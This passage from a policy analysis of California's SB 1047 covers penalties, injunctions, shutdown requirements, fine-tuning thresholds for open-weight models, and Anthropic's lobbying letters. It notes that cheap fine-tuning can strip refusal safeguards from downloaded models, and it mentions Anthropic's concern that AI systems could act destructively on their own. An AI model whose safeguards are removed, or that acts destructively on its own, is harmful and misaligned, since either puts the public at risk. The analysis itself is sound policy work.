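| False certification of compliance | Perjury | No new crime |
| Civil penalty on a cloud operator | Same percentages as for developers | Up to $50,000, then $100,000, with a limit of $10 million for related violations |
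| Who can sue | Attorney General, and the Labor Commissioner over some whistleblower violations | Attorney General |

The harm condition is almost the same in the July and enrolled texts, but in August the legislature moved it from injunctions to penalties. The July text allowed injunctions before harm only where a model posed an imminent risk or threat. The enrolled text dropped that limit, so it is not quite accurate to say that these injunctions "survived" the August amendments.

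When the legislature moved the condition, it also tightened it. The July condition was that the *model* had caused harm, while the enrolled text requires the *violation* to cause the harm or to be an imminent risk or threat itself. Suppose a covered model contributes to a fatal accident, and its developer also filed a safety report two days late. The model would have met the July condition, but the late report would not have justified a penalty under the enrolled text, because it had nothing to do with the death.

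The condition for penalties did not require a critical harm, so a court could have fined a developer over a violation that led to one injury or a modest amount of property damage.

The words "imminent risk or threat to public safety" leave some doubt about when penalties could still apply. If "imminent" describes only the risk, any threat to public safety would be enough, and a developer that released a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm would almost automatically have met that test. The more natural reading is that the threat must be imminent too, and a developer's lawyers would have insisted on it.

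The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* said developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk, and gave "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement" as the reason. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) described the amended bill likewise. Both descriptions are slightly too broad, because a developer that retaliated against a whistleblower could still have faced a penalty under the state's Labor Code, even if no one outside the company was harmed.

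Cloud operators and auditors could also have faced fines even if no harm had occurred. A cloud company that failed to check a customer's identity risked a $50,000 fine, but the customer could train a covered model without any safety protocol and risk no fine unless harm or an imminent danger followed.

### Injunctions and shutdown orders

The sponsors' overview calls the change to injunctions a "simplification" that brings the bill closer to existing California law. According to the overview, that law sets a high bar because a court grants an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury. But an injury can be irreparable without being imminent, so the change gave the state more room to act early than the July version did.

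The Future of Life Institute gave two examples of orders a court might issue before a critical harm occurred. The court could tell a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability, or to reduce an unreasonable risk before continuing to sell access to the model. For a company that earns large revenues from one model, losing a few months of sales could easily cost more than the fine that the August amendments removed.

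The July text expressly allowed orders to modify, shut down or delete a model and any derivatives the developer controlled. The enrolled text doesn't mention these orders. It keeps a clause allowing "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", and an ordinary injunction can forbid a company to run a model, so a court could probably still have ordered a shutdown. Deletion would have been harder to justify, because a company can restart a model it has shut down but would have to pay to retrain one it has deleted.

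### The perjury penalty

Under the July text, a senior officer would have had to sign the developer's annual certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury, the crime of swearing to something one knows to be false. The Legislature acknowledged in its summary of the bill that this would expand the scope of the crime.

An officer who made an honest mistake would not have committed perjury. But the officer would have had to swear that the company had met standards such as "reasonable assurance", which no court had yet interpreted for AI, while relying on the technical judgement of many other people. Even an executive with no intention of lying would understandably dislike signing this.

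The August amendments replaced the certificate with an unsworn "statement of compliance" with much the same contents. According to the sponsors' overview, the bill now created no new criminal liability, and existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would cover the statements. An executive who lied to the Attorney General would therefore still have taken a legal risk.

Removing the criminal penalty for false certification fully met the objection to it. The state gave up little, because prosecutors would have had to prove that an officer knew the certification was false. The state would still have received the information in the statement and the name of a senior person responsible for it.

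### What 10% and 30% would have meant

Both texts capped the civil penalty at a share of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, calculated at average cloud prices at the time of training. The cap was 10% for a first violation and 30% for each later one. If the computing power cost $100 million, a court could have imposed up to $10 million for the first violation and up to $30 million for each later one.

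The total excluded salaries and the cost of data. The privacy committee's June analysis had described a larger base, the whole cost of developing the model except for labour. Because the total was based on cloud prices, a company could not reduce its potential penalty by training on its own chips at a lower cost.

Neither text included a rule for counting violations. Under the July text, a developer without a protocol would have broken its duties to implement one and to send a copy to the Frontier Model Division. It would also have been unable to certify its compliance truthfully. For a $100 million model, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million if a court treated these failures as a single violation, or $70 million if it found a first violation and two later ones ($10 million + $30 million + $30 million).

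The maximum penalty for a fine-tuned model was also unclear. Suppose a company used $12 million of computing power to turn someone else's $100 million model into a new covered model. A maximum of 10 per cent would be $1.2 million if calculated on the company's own spending, but $11.2 million if the "computing power used to train the covered model" included the original training.

These penalties are small compared with a critical harm. In the earlier power-grid example, a $10 million penalty would have been 1.25% of the $800 million in damage. After a catastrophe, a developer would have worried much more about being sued for damages. The penalty mattered most when nobody had suffered a loss to sue over, and the August amendments removed it in most of those cases.

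### A developer with no protocol

Suppose that in 2027 a company spends just over $100 million on computing power to train a covered model. It releases the model without writing or publishing a safety and security protocol. The model harms no one, and there is no sign of imminent danger.

The July text required developers to write a protocol and send it to the Division, but not to publish it. Failing to write one was a violation. The Division would have noticed that the protocol was missing and could have advised the Attorney General, who could have sued for about $10 million, or more if the court counted several violations.

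But the Attorney General could not have obtained an injunction ordering the company to write a protocol, since the model had hurt nobody and posed no imminent risk. The clause on "any other relief" might have allowed such an order, though a court would probably have hesitated to let a general phrase override a specific limit. The company could have paid its fine and continued without a protocol, at the risk of a $30 million penalty for another violation.

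Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General could not have collected the penalty but could have asked for the injunction. The company would have argued that a missing document does not threaten anyone with irreparable injury. The Attorney General would have replied that the protocol exists to prevent mass casualties, which are irreparable.

A court might well have ordered the company to write and publish the protocol, since this would have been a small burden. It would have been harder to persuade a judge to stop the company from offering its model in the meantime. If the company disobeyed a court order, a judge could have punished it for contempt.

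Under the enrolled text, a company could therefore have ignored the requirement until the state sued and then complied, losing only its legal fees, possibly the state's as well, and some goodwill. The fine in the July text would have given almost any company a reason to write the protocol without a lawsuit, because writing one should cost far less than $10 million. The enrolled text was better suited to a company that would rather pay a fine than comply, or one whose model was dangerous enough to need a court order quickly.

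Mowshowitz thought a few of the August compromises somewhat weakened the bill's protections. The compromise on enforcement before harm is hard to defend on grounds of scientific uncertainty when a developer has published no protocol, because anyone can check whether it has. Even Anthropic, the best-known advocate of deterrence, accepted that the state should be able to act against such a developer.

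### The argument for deterrence

The main argument for waiting until harm occurs is that people knew little about how to prevent it. In an established industry, a regulator can require precautions that have worked for decades, but in 2024 AI companies were still doing original research to find out which tests and safeguards worked.

In a July 2024 letter to the legislature, Anthropic offered its own experience as evidence. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting a policy for managing catastrophic risks. The company found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. The policy was the first of its kind in the industry and was less than a year old at the time of the letter.

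If the state had imposed penalties at that stage for departing from a standard, it might have chosen the wrong standard. Companies would then have spent money on measures that did not work, and might have avoided better ones for fear of breaking the rules. Under a deterrence model, the state would not have to know in advance which measures work. It would make companies pay for the catastrophes they cause and leave them to find the best way to prevent those catastrophes.

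This argument has a general version in law and economics, the study of how legal rules change people's incentives. Liability works well when the person creating a risk understands it better than the government does, because that person can choose the cheapest effective precaution. It also costs less to administer, because courts only have to deal with cases where something went wrong, while a regulator has to check every company every year.

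This is a good argument against fining developers whose tests officials consider inadequate. The July text allowed such fines, because it required the protocol to provide reasonable assurance and let the state penalise a failure before any harm occurred. The argument is much weaker against fines for hiding a safety incident or skipping an audit. A state can tell that a company has missed a 72-hour reporting deadline without knowing the best way to test an AI model. The August amendments removed the penalty for both kinds of failure when no harm or imminent danger resulted.

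### The argument for prevention

Deterrence works only if a company expects to pay for the harm it causes. Economists and lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay what a court would order. No company can lose more than it has, so once damages would exceed its assets, a larger catastrophe gives it no further financial reason to be careful.

Suppose, for illustration, that a $10 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. On average it would prevent $50 million of harm, so it is well worth buying. But a company worth $5 billion can lose at most a tenth of the damage, so the precaution would save it only $5 million on average, half of what it costs. If the company cares only about money, it will not buy the precaution, even if it knows exactly how large the risk is.

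How serious this problem is depends on the developer and the disaster. A large technology company could pay for $500 million of damage, the bill's threshold for some critical harms. A start-up that had just spent its investors' money on a training run might not be able to. No AI company could compensate the victims of a pandemic that killed millions of people.

Both texts of SB 1047 required courts to ignore corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and the structure would frustrate recovery. This would have stopped a wealthy company from escaping liability by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with no money. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability for violations onto customers. But it did not require developers to carry insurance, and none of these rules could have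 made a company pay more than its whole corporate group had.

Punitive damages could in principle also give developers a reason to guard against large accidents, if courts made careless developers pay far more than the damage caused by small ones. The bill allowed punitive damages under section 3294 of the Civil Code, but that section reserves them for oppression, fraud or malice, so they would not apply to ordinary carelessness.

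Another problem is that some harms are irreversible. Damages can pay to rebuild a power station, but they cannot bring back the dead, and they come too late to help the state correct a bad policy. Deterrence relies on companies and courts learning from accidents which precautions are reasonable. That is acceptable when the accidents are small, but much less so when a single one could kill thousands of people.

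The privacy committee quoted a similar warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that governments would almost certainly be too late if they waited for concrete harms before regulating frontier AI. The think tank reasoned that AI advances faster than policy, the abilities of new systems are hard to predict, and models spread quickly once they exist. This rapid spread is a particular problem for court orders, because an order made after criminals have copied a model can bind the developer but will not make the criminals delete their copies.

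Anthropic's approach also lets developers act on their own estimates of the risk. Anthropic thought this should appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril". This is a serious weakness for prevention, because most of the peril falls on other people if the sceptic is wrong. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion will spend almost nothing to prevent it, however large the possible damages.

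Deterrence therefore relies on developers to judge the danger, while pre-harm rules rely on the state. Developers have better information but also reasons to be optimistic. In an open letter that the committee placed at the start of its analysis, current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

### How likely and how sudden

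Suppose that pre-harm enforcement costs the industry $50 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by a tenth. If that chance would otherwise be 1 in 100, the rules prevent an average of $100 million of damage a year, which is more than they cost. At 1 in 10,000 they prevent only $1 million, and they break even at 1 in 200. These figures are also invented, but people who disagreed about SB 1047 often disagreed about the danger by much more than this, so they could have accepted every other number and still reached opposite conclusions.

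If AI causes a series of small accidents before a large one, the enrolled text looks fairly strong. Its penalties would have applied to any bodily harm or property damage that a violation caused, so the state could have punished careless developers early. Other companies would have seen what went wrong, and courts would have had real cases in which to define reasonable care.

If the first serious accident is a catastrophe, this process never starts. The exception for imminent risks would help little, because the Attorney General would have to recognise the danger and prove that it was imminent. A model might give no sign of a dangerous ability until someone used it in an attack.

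The state's best chance in that case would be an injunction based on early evidence of an unreasonable risk. The enrolled text provided several sources of such evidence, including audits and incident reports. Employees could also warn the Attorney General about a dangerous model even if their employer had broken no law. But developers would file incident reports only after an incident, and auditors and employees could report only dangers that somebody had noticed.

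Beliefs about risk do not alone determine whether someone supports penalties before harm occurs. Anthropic told the legislature that there was a "strong likelihood" of AI systems becoming capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, but it favoured deterrence because it doubted that state officials would choose the right precautions. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely might still support fines for missing protocols, because a protocol is a small burden and their estimate could be wrong.

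## Responsibility for copies and modified versions of open-weight models

Developers release open-weight models so that anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and modify it. Meta released its Llama models this way, and documents from 2024 usually call such models "open source". A court order against the developer cannot reach copies that other people have already downloaded.

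Open-weight developers and their allies objected that developers could not shut down other people's copies of a model or stop someone from making a copy dangerous. The amendments fully met the shutdown objection. They also exempted anyone who modified a model cheaply from duties under the bill, but this left the original developer responsible for those modifications, which it had little power to prevent.

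### What open-weight developers feared

Meta trained Llama to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, scams and bomb-making. But Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out that research had shown fine-tuning easily removes such safeguards, and that Meta probably could not stop a stranger from removing them from a downloaded copy. Because SB 1047 also applied to modified versions, the only way to comply might be to keep the weights private.

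Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained to Wiener about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In May, an industry coalition had warned in a letter published by the software trade association SIIA (2024) that the bill could make developers liable for uses "over which they have no control".

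Other critics worried about the companies that depend on open models. In an August letter to Wiener, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote that smaller companies had access to many advanced models only because bigger companies had released them. She expected those releases to stop if the law made the original developer liable for other people's misuse. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported the same fear that Meta would stop releasing its models. It also reported that Wiener had promised changes on fine-tuning and shutdown.

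### Full shutdown

Every version of the bill required developers to be able to perform a "full shutdown" of a covered model. In the April version, this meant stopping the model, its copies and its derivatives on all computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". Because the text did not specify which person, read literally it required a developer to be able to switch off a copy on anybody's server, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

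The California Legislature's 5 June text replaced "a person" with the original developer and the operators of computing clusters. It also excluded models obtained under a licence that was neither granted selectively nor negotiated separately, such as the standard licence on a downloadable model. The California Chamber of Commerce called this exclusion insufficient and "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

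Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the definition so that the duty extended only to derivatives "controlled by a developer", and an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. The committee explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into its hardware rather than the model, so the open-source community "can rest easy" about kill switches in the models it downloads. The enrolled text applied the same limit to the covered model itself. The duty to report safety incidents also excluded derivatives the developer did not control.

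Lofgren was still objecting to "kill switches" seven weeks after the committee's rewrite. By then, the bill required a developer to have an off switch for its own systems, but not to include one in models it released for download.

Some downloaded copies could still have been shut down. Cloud operators would have had to be able to shut down the resources of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, including resources used only to run one. A copy on someone's own hardware could not have been shut down this way.

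The concession substantially weakened the bill's safety protections, because a shutdown would be most useful for models that nobody can recall. Mowshowitz described the result as a special exemption for open models. But keeping the original requirement would have effectively banned the release of weights, which the bill's supporters said they did not want. The idea of a shutdown requirement returned in California in 2026.

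### How much fine-tuning made someone a developer

The April text had no fine-tuning threshold, and any modified copy was a derivative. According to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a guide to the bill at that stage, all the requirements fell on the original developer and none on people who built on an existing model. Small modifiers were therefore already exempt, but the rule was absurd for large ones. A company could have spent $1 billion on further training of someone else's open model, and the original developer would still have been responsible for the result.

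The 5 June text ended the original developer's responsibility once someone had fine-tuned the model with more than 25% of the computing power used to train it. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz disliked that day's amendments overall but called this one "The Big Fix". He reasoned that when someone adds less than a quarter, the original developer has still done most of the work and so remains responsible for the consequences.

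Modifiers could apply a percentage only if they knew the original total, so the 5 June text required developers to give them enough information to tell whether they had crossed the threshold. The privacy committee removed this duty when it replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee also stated expressly that anyone who reached that number became the developer of a new covered model.

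The two thresholds were close for the smallest covered models, since 3 × 10^25 is 30% of 10^26, but the difference would have grown with model size. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the old threshold would have been 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the new one. The fixed number was therefore better for developers of very large open models, because responsibility could pass to a modifier who added only 3% to the original training.

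In August the legislature added the $10 million floor, which no agency could change except for the annual inflation adjustment. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the floor as a protection for open source and says that a person must do the full amount of fine-tuning alone to become a developer. Otherwise someone who downloaded an already modified model, with no record of how much computing had gone into it, might have crossed the threshold without knowing. If several companies split one large fine-tuning run to avoid the rule, the sponsors expected courts to recognize the evasion under ordinary legal principles.

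### Two users of one model

Suppose a company spends just over $100 million to train a model with just over 10^26 operations, then releases the weights. Under the enrolled text, a user who fine-tuned a copy became a developer only by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. A user who spent $1 million on computing power would not be a developer. One who spent $15 million would be a developer only if that bought enough operations, which depends on the price of computing at the time.

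| User's spending | Price of 10^18 operations | Operations bought | Who is responsible for the modified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 | 10^24 | Original company |
| $1 million | 40 cents | 2.5 × 10^24 | Original company |
| $15 million | $1 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Original company |
| $15 million | 40 cents | 3.75 × 10^25 | The user |

Responsibility for a $15 million modification would have passed from the original company to whoever paid for it once the price of computing fell to 50 cents per 10^18 operations. In 2024 the price was probably higher. Mowshowitz cited rough estimates of $70 million to $110 million for 10^26 operations. At those prices $15 million buys between 1.4 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 operations, too few to shift responsibility away from the original company. Mowshowitz's short summary of the August text puts the dividing line at $10 million, which is right only once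 10^18 operations cost less than about 33 cents.

If the $15 million user did qualify, that user would have needed a safety and security protocol before starting to fine-tune, and would have had all the other duties of a developer. The original company would still have had to describe in its own protocol how its tests addressed the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model.

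The user who spent $1 million modifying the model would have had no duties under the bill, though criminal law and ordinary negligence law would still have applied. The original company would have been responsible for the modified version, but not automatically liable for what the user did with it. If the user had removed the model's refusals and used it to attack a water system, the Attorney General could have won a penalty only by showing that the company had broken one of its duties and that the violation caused harm. A company that had tested only the version that refuses dangerous requests would have been vulnerable to such a claim, because the bill required its testing procedure to assess the risks of "post-training modifications," which included removing safeguards.

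The bill also had a drafting problem. The California Legislature's enrolled text defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Taken literally, this wording makes the $1 million version neither a new covered model nor a derivative. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024), repeated the wording. The legal blog Inside Global Tech described the clause as covering copies fine-tuned with *at least* 3 × 10^25 operations, the opposite of the enrolled text.

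The legislature almost certainly did not intend the gap. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* treats any modified version of a covered model as a derivative, and Mowshowitz's guide assigns all the cheaper fine-tunes to the original developer. A court would probably have read the bill the same way, since courts were to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. Still, two sets of lawyers gave incompatible readings of the clause that mattered most to open-weight developers.

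### "Materially enabled" and public information

Before the June amendments, the bill treated a model as dangerous only if it could be used to cause a catastrophe in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. The privacy committee thought this test excluded too many harms. For example, it said, the maker of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree could argue that anyone can pick up a knife. The committee replaced the test with one covering harms "caused or enabled" by a model, and added a narrower exception for information that was already public.

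This trade was bad for open-weight developers because almost any tool a criminal uses "enables" the crime to some extent. Outside the exception for information, a developer could no longer argue that its model had made little difference.

The August amendments restored much of that defence by changing "enabled" to "materially enabled" in the definition of critical harm. They also excluded harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. The sponsors gave the example of a criminal who makes a safe model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be responsible, because access to its model did not help.

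The bill did not define "materially". According to the Section-By-Section Summary, judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning whether the harm would have happened without it. That test gives an odd result when several open models are equally capable, because an attacker who used one could have used another, and each developer could argue that its own release made no difference. A court that asked whether the model had contributed substantially to the harm would reach the opposite answer. The choice of test alone might have decided whether the original developer in the $1 million example won or lost.

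For harms caused by information, the final wording was stricter than the June version, which exempted any "publicly accessible" information. The committee called that exception "imperfect", partly because an AI model could have put the information online in the first place, and Wiener agreed to keep working on it. The enrolled text required that an ordinary person could reasonably get the information from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives, so a developer could not claim this exception on the grounds that a rival's covered model gave the same answers.

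The reference to an ordinary person also narrowed the exception. The sponsors' example was a model that assembles obscure virology papers into a method for making a bioweapon. Each paper may be public, but only an expert could find and combine them, so the exception would not apply. This change made the bill stricter for developers, though most of the amendments relaxed it.

### CalCompute and the University of California

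The sponsors also said a change to CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, would help open-source and academic researchers. Earlier versions of the bill gave the project to the Department of Technology, which would have hired consultants to plan it. In June, Wiener promised the privacy committee that he would place it in the state's university system, and the August amendments required a 14-member consortium to make "reasonable efforts" to establish it within the University of California.

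CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in the bill, was a modest concession. A consortium was to write a plan for it by 1 January 2026, but only if the legislature funded the work in a later budget. Mowshowitz noted that the legislature also cannot simply tell the University of California what to do. A working cluster could have helped researchers who cannot afford large amounts of computing power, but it would not have helped a company worried about what strangers might do with its weights.

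### Who should answer for a cheap modification?

The privacy committee doubted the fine-tuning threshold because GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times the roughly 200,000 that begin to change a model's behaviour. The committee admitted that the leak behind the GPT-4 figure "may not be entirely reliable", but even if the true figure were a tenth as large, the ratio would still be about 6.5 million to one.

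Suppose a developer used 10^26 operations to train a model on 13 trillion tokens, and fine-tuning takes the same number of operations per token. Fine-tuning the model on 200,000 tokens would then take about 1.5 × 10^18 operations and cost about $1.50, at one dollar per 10^18 operations. The threshold at which someone fine-tuning a model would count as a developer was about 20 million times higher.

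A change in behaviour is not necessarily dangerous, since a company may fine-tune a model only to make it answer in a certain style. But the comparison shows that a threshold in operations measures how much computing someone did, which is a poor guide to how much danger they added. Lowering the threshold would not have solved this, because one low enough to cover everyone who removes safeguards would also have required thousands of harmless users to write safety protocols, and criminals would have ignored the requirement.

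Open-weight advocates wanted to hold the person who does the harm responsible. The Chamber argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm, not with a developer who could not foresee or block every use. The *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, published by the think tank R Street Institute, called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". It added that researchers use open models to study how AI works and how to make it safer, so fewer releases could mean less safety research.

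The advocates could also cite a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which on 30 July 2024 recommended gathering more evidence before regulating open models (Fenwick, *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, 2024).

The case for leaving the duty with the original developer rests on the same fact that troubled Meta, that anyone can remove a model's safeguards for very little money. Releasing the weights therefore also releases the version without safeguards. The developer is the last party who can prevent this, since it cannot take the weights back. The person who modifies the model may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay for the damage. Mowshowitz argued that if any fine-tuning at all ended the developer's responsibility, there would in effect be no rules for open models. A developer could comply on paper by adding safeguards that it knew people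 would strip out within days.

Both sides have a point, because a modifier can contribute different things. If the original model could already design a weapon and the user only removed its refusals, the dangerous capability came from the developer. It came from the user if they trained the model on private laboratory data that taught it something new. The threshold treats these cases alike when the modifications cost the same. The "materially enabled" test and the question of whether the developer had taken reasonable care were better suited to telling them apart, but a court would have considered both only after the release.

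This uncertainty is the best argument the open-weight side had left after August. A developer could have released the weights of a model that was useless for mass harm even without its safeguards, after paying for tests and an audit, but might have had no lawful way to release one that was dangerous without them. Mowshowitz accepted that consequence, writing that if the bill hampered open models more than closed ones, it would be because open models were more dangerous. The difficult cases would have been those where the tests were inconclusive and a company's lawyers had to guess how a court would judge the release years later. Keeping the weights private would often have been safer for the company, even if releasing them would have done more good than harm.

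The open-source organisations did not accept the compromise. On 8 August, Mozilla (2024), the AI research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face told Wiener that they supported the goal of responsible development but wanted further changes to protect open source. After the final votes, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) still warned of "serious harm" to the open-source ecosystem, and some investors and academics stayed opposed for similar reasons.

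## What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic's influence on SB 1047 is easier to trace than anyone else's, because the company listed its demands before the August amendments and assessed the result afterwards. It sent its first letter on 23 July 2024 to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee the bill had to pass before reaching the Assembly floor. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), the Assembly Judiciary Committee had passed the bill by nine votes to one on 2 July, and Wicks's committee was due to hear it on 7 August.

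### The letter of 23 July

Anthropic took a "support if amended" position in its letter, which in California lobbying means that an organisation does not support a bill now but will if the legislature makes stated changes. Anthropic promised support only if the legislature made every change on its list. It wrote that it "may or may not support the bill" if the final committee accepted only some of them.

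Anthropic was convinced that AI systems would soon be dangerous, because people could misuse them for cyberattacks or bioweapons and because the systems could act destructively on their own. It also thought private companies had too little incentive to manage these risks and that regulation should give them more.

Anthropic wanted to keep the bill's "safety core", the idea that frontier AI companies should have a plan for catastrophic risk, be honest with the public about how the plan works, and have a reason to make it effective. It blamed the broad opposition to SB 1047 largely on provisions outside this core.

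The company had applied its own plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to two major product launches, and it called the work a reasonable burden for anyone able to spend $100 million on a model. June testimony from Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that researches how to test AI models, supports this. In the transcript published as CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), he estimated that safety tests took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million, at most a few per cent of a $100 million training run. METR took no position on the bill.

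Anthropic offered more liability after harm occurred in exchange for less enforcement beforehand. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a weakness in its protocol had materially contributed, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that developers can train an AI model to refuse, so they have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. A laptop manufacturer can't prevent a terrorist from planning an attack on its product, and Anthropic thought courts were right not to blame it. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted liability to rest instead with the user who meant to do harm.

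### The demands checked against the enrolled bill

The table splits Anthropic's list into 17 items and compares each with the California Legislature's enrolled text.

| Anthropic's demand | Enrolled bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No Division; the Government Operations Agency takes over its main rule-making work | Granted |
| Let that agency raise the computing threshold but not lower it | Agency can move it either way | Partly granted |
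| Before harm, act only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines on developers mostly need harm or imminent risk; injunctions do not | Partly granted |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | First of four listed considerations | Granted |
| Have developers publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the Division | Same, and the Attorney General can ask for full copies | Granted |
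| Remove uniform pricing | No pricing rules | Granted |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Checks stay | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements and breaches of the protocol | Also protects warnings about dangerous models | Refused |
| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Duties stay, but contractors can use the developer's internal reporting process | Partly granted |
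| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | Refused |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | More than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Partly granted |
| Replace deletion of weights with "full securing", meaning a few heavily guarded copies | No mention of deletion or of full securing | Partly granted |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | No new crime | Granted |
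| Expect less exact and less reproducible tests | Details come later, but outsiders must be able to repeat the tests | Partly granted |
| Make sure developers can have outsiders test a model before release | Reasonable evaluation does not trigger the duties that apply before use | Granted |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from critical harm | No exclusion; a developer's duties give way only where they strictly conflict with a federal contract | Refused |
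| Remove the catch-all clause on "other grave harms" | Clause stays | Refused |

In all, Anthropic had six demands granted, six partly granted and five refused. The demands differ greatly in importance, and some of the results are odd.

Anthropic had wanted to restrict injunctions before harm, but the amended bill still allowed them for any of its provisions. The limit on fines went further than Anthropic had asked, because it also covered failing to publish a protocol, ignoring one or lying about one. Anthropic had been willing to let the state act against those failures before harm occurred. The bill banned false statements about a protocol only where they already broke another state law. Anthropic considered honesty part of the safety core and had proposed a stronger rule.

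Anthropic also wanted each developer to decide what went into its protocol. The enrolled bill let developers choose their tests and safeguards but set nine requirements for every protocol.

The fine-tuning rule uses Anthropic's number but works differently. A covered model trained from scratch cost more than $100 million, so the greater of Anthropic's two figures would always have been 10% of the original model's cost, or $100 million for a $1 billion model. The enrolled text required 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the original model had cost. Those operations cost $30 million at one dollar per 10^18. At that price, a company that spent $50 million modifying the $1 billion model would have become a developer under the enrolled text but not under Anthropic's rule. Spending $15 million to modify a model that had cost just over $100 million would have made a company a developer only under Anthropic's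 rule.

Anthropic listed the military exclusion, the incident deadline and the deletion of weights under "minor changes". It argued that a 72-hour deadline was short enough to distract the people dealing with an incident, and that debates about military AI belonged with the federal government. The 15-day deadline returned a year later in SB 53, which Wiener carried and Anthropic endorsed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

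### The letter of 21 August

Six days after Wiener announced the amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024), which roughly matches the table. Anthropic judged the bill "substantially improved" and thought that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this.

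Amodei named three main benefits of the bill. It would require every developer of a covered model to adopt a protocol and be honest about it, when some companies still had none and others were vague about theirs. Its clearer standard of care would give developers a reason to prevent misuse by others. It would also require companies to put money into the science of reducing risk as well as into making models more powerful. Amodei thought serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that the bill's burden was feasible given that risk.

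In one of these points, Amodei slightly overstated the bill's flexibility. He wrote that the details of a protocol were up to the company, which is hard to reconcile with the nine required elements.

Anthropic's remaining concerns were mostly about officials' discretion. Auditors would have to follow the Government Operations Agency's rules while checking compliance with the whole bill, including the open-ended duty of reasonable care. Anthropic expected this arrangement to work without unnecessary enforcement but worried that the wording was ambiguous. It called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach". It also listed the customer checks, the incident deadline and the whistleblower rules as problems the legislature had not addressed.

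Anthropic did not say in the letter that it supported SB 1047, which was consistent with the terms it had set in July, since the legislature had made only some of the changes. Its favourable verdict was also conditional. Anthropic thought the remaining burdens would be manageable if the executive branch was "judicious" in carrying out the law. The letter gave Newsom a cautious recommendation from a company the bill would regulate, along with a list of that company's doubts.

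### Which amendments Anthropic caused

Wiener gave Anthropic some of the credit for the amendments. In his statement of 15 August, quoted by Crouse, he said they did not reflect "100% of the changes requested by Anthropic" but that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments proposed", without saying which ones. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, wrote that the legislature had taken Anthropic's advice, while Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) credited "Anthropic and others". The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* does not name Anthropic.

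Wiener had a reason to emphasise Anthropic's part, since conceding to a company known for its safety work looks better than conceding to a trade association. His statement is good evidence that the letter mattered, but it is little evidence about any particular clause. The evidence is stronger where Anthropic proposed a specific figure or mechanism that was missing from the July text and the legislature adopted it a few weeks later.

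The best example is the clause on reasonable care. Anthropic had asked for the "quality of the company's SSP" (its safety and security protocol) to count when a court decided whether a developer had exercised reasonable care. The enrolled text lists "the quality of a developer's safety and security protocol" first among the factors to consider. The sponsors were already thinking along similar lines. Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice had told the June hearing that the bill would clarify developers' duty of care by building on tort law. But the idea of considering the protocol's quality appears to have come from Anthropic.

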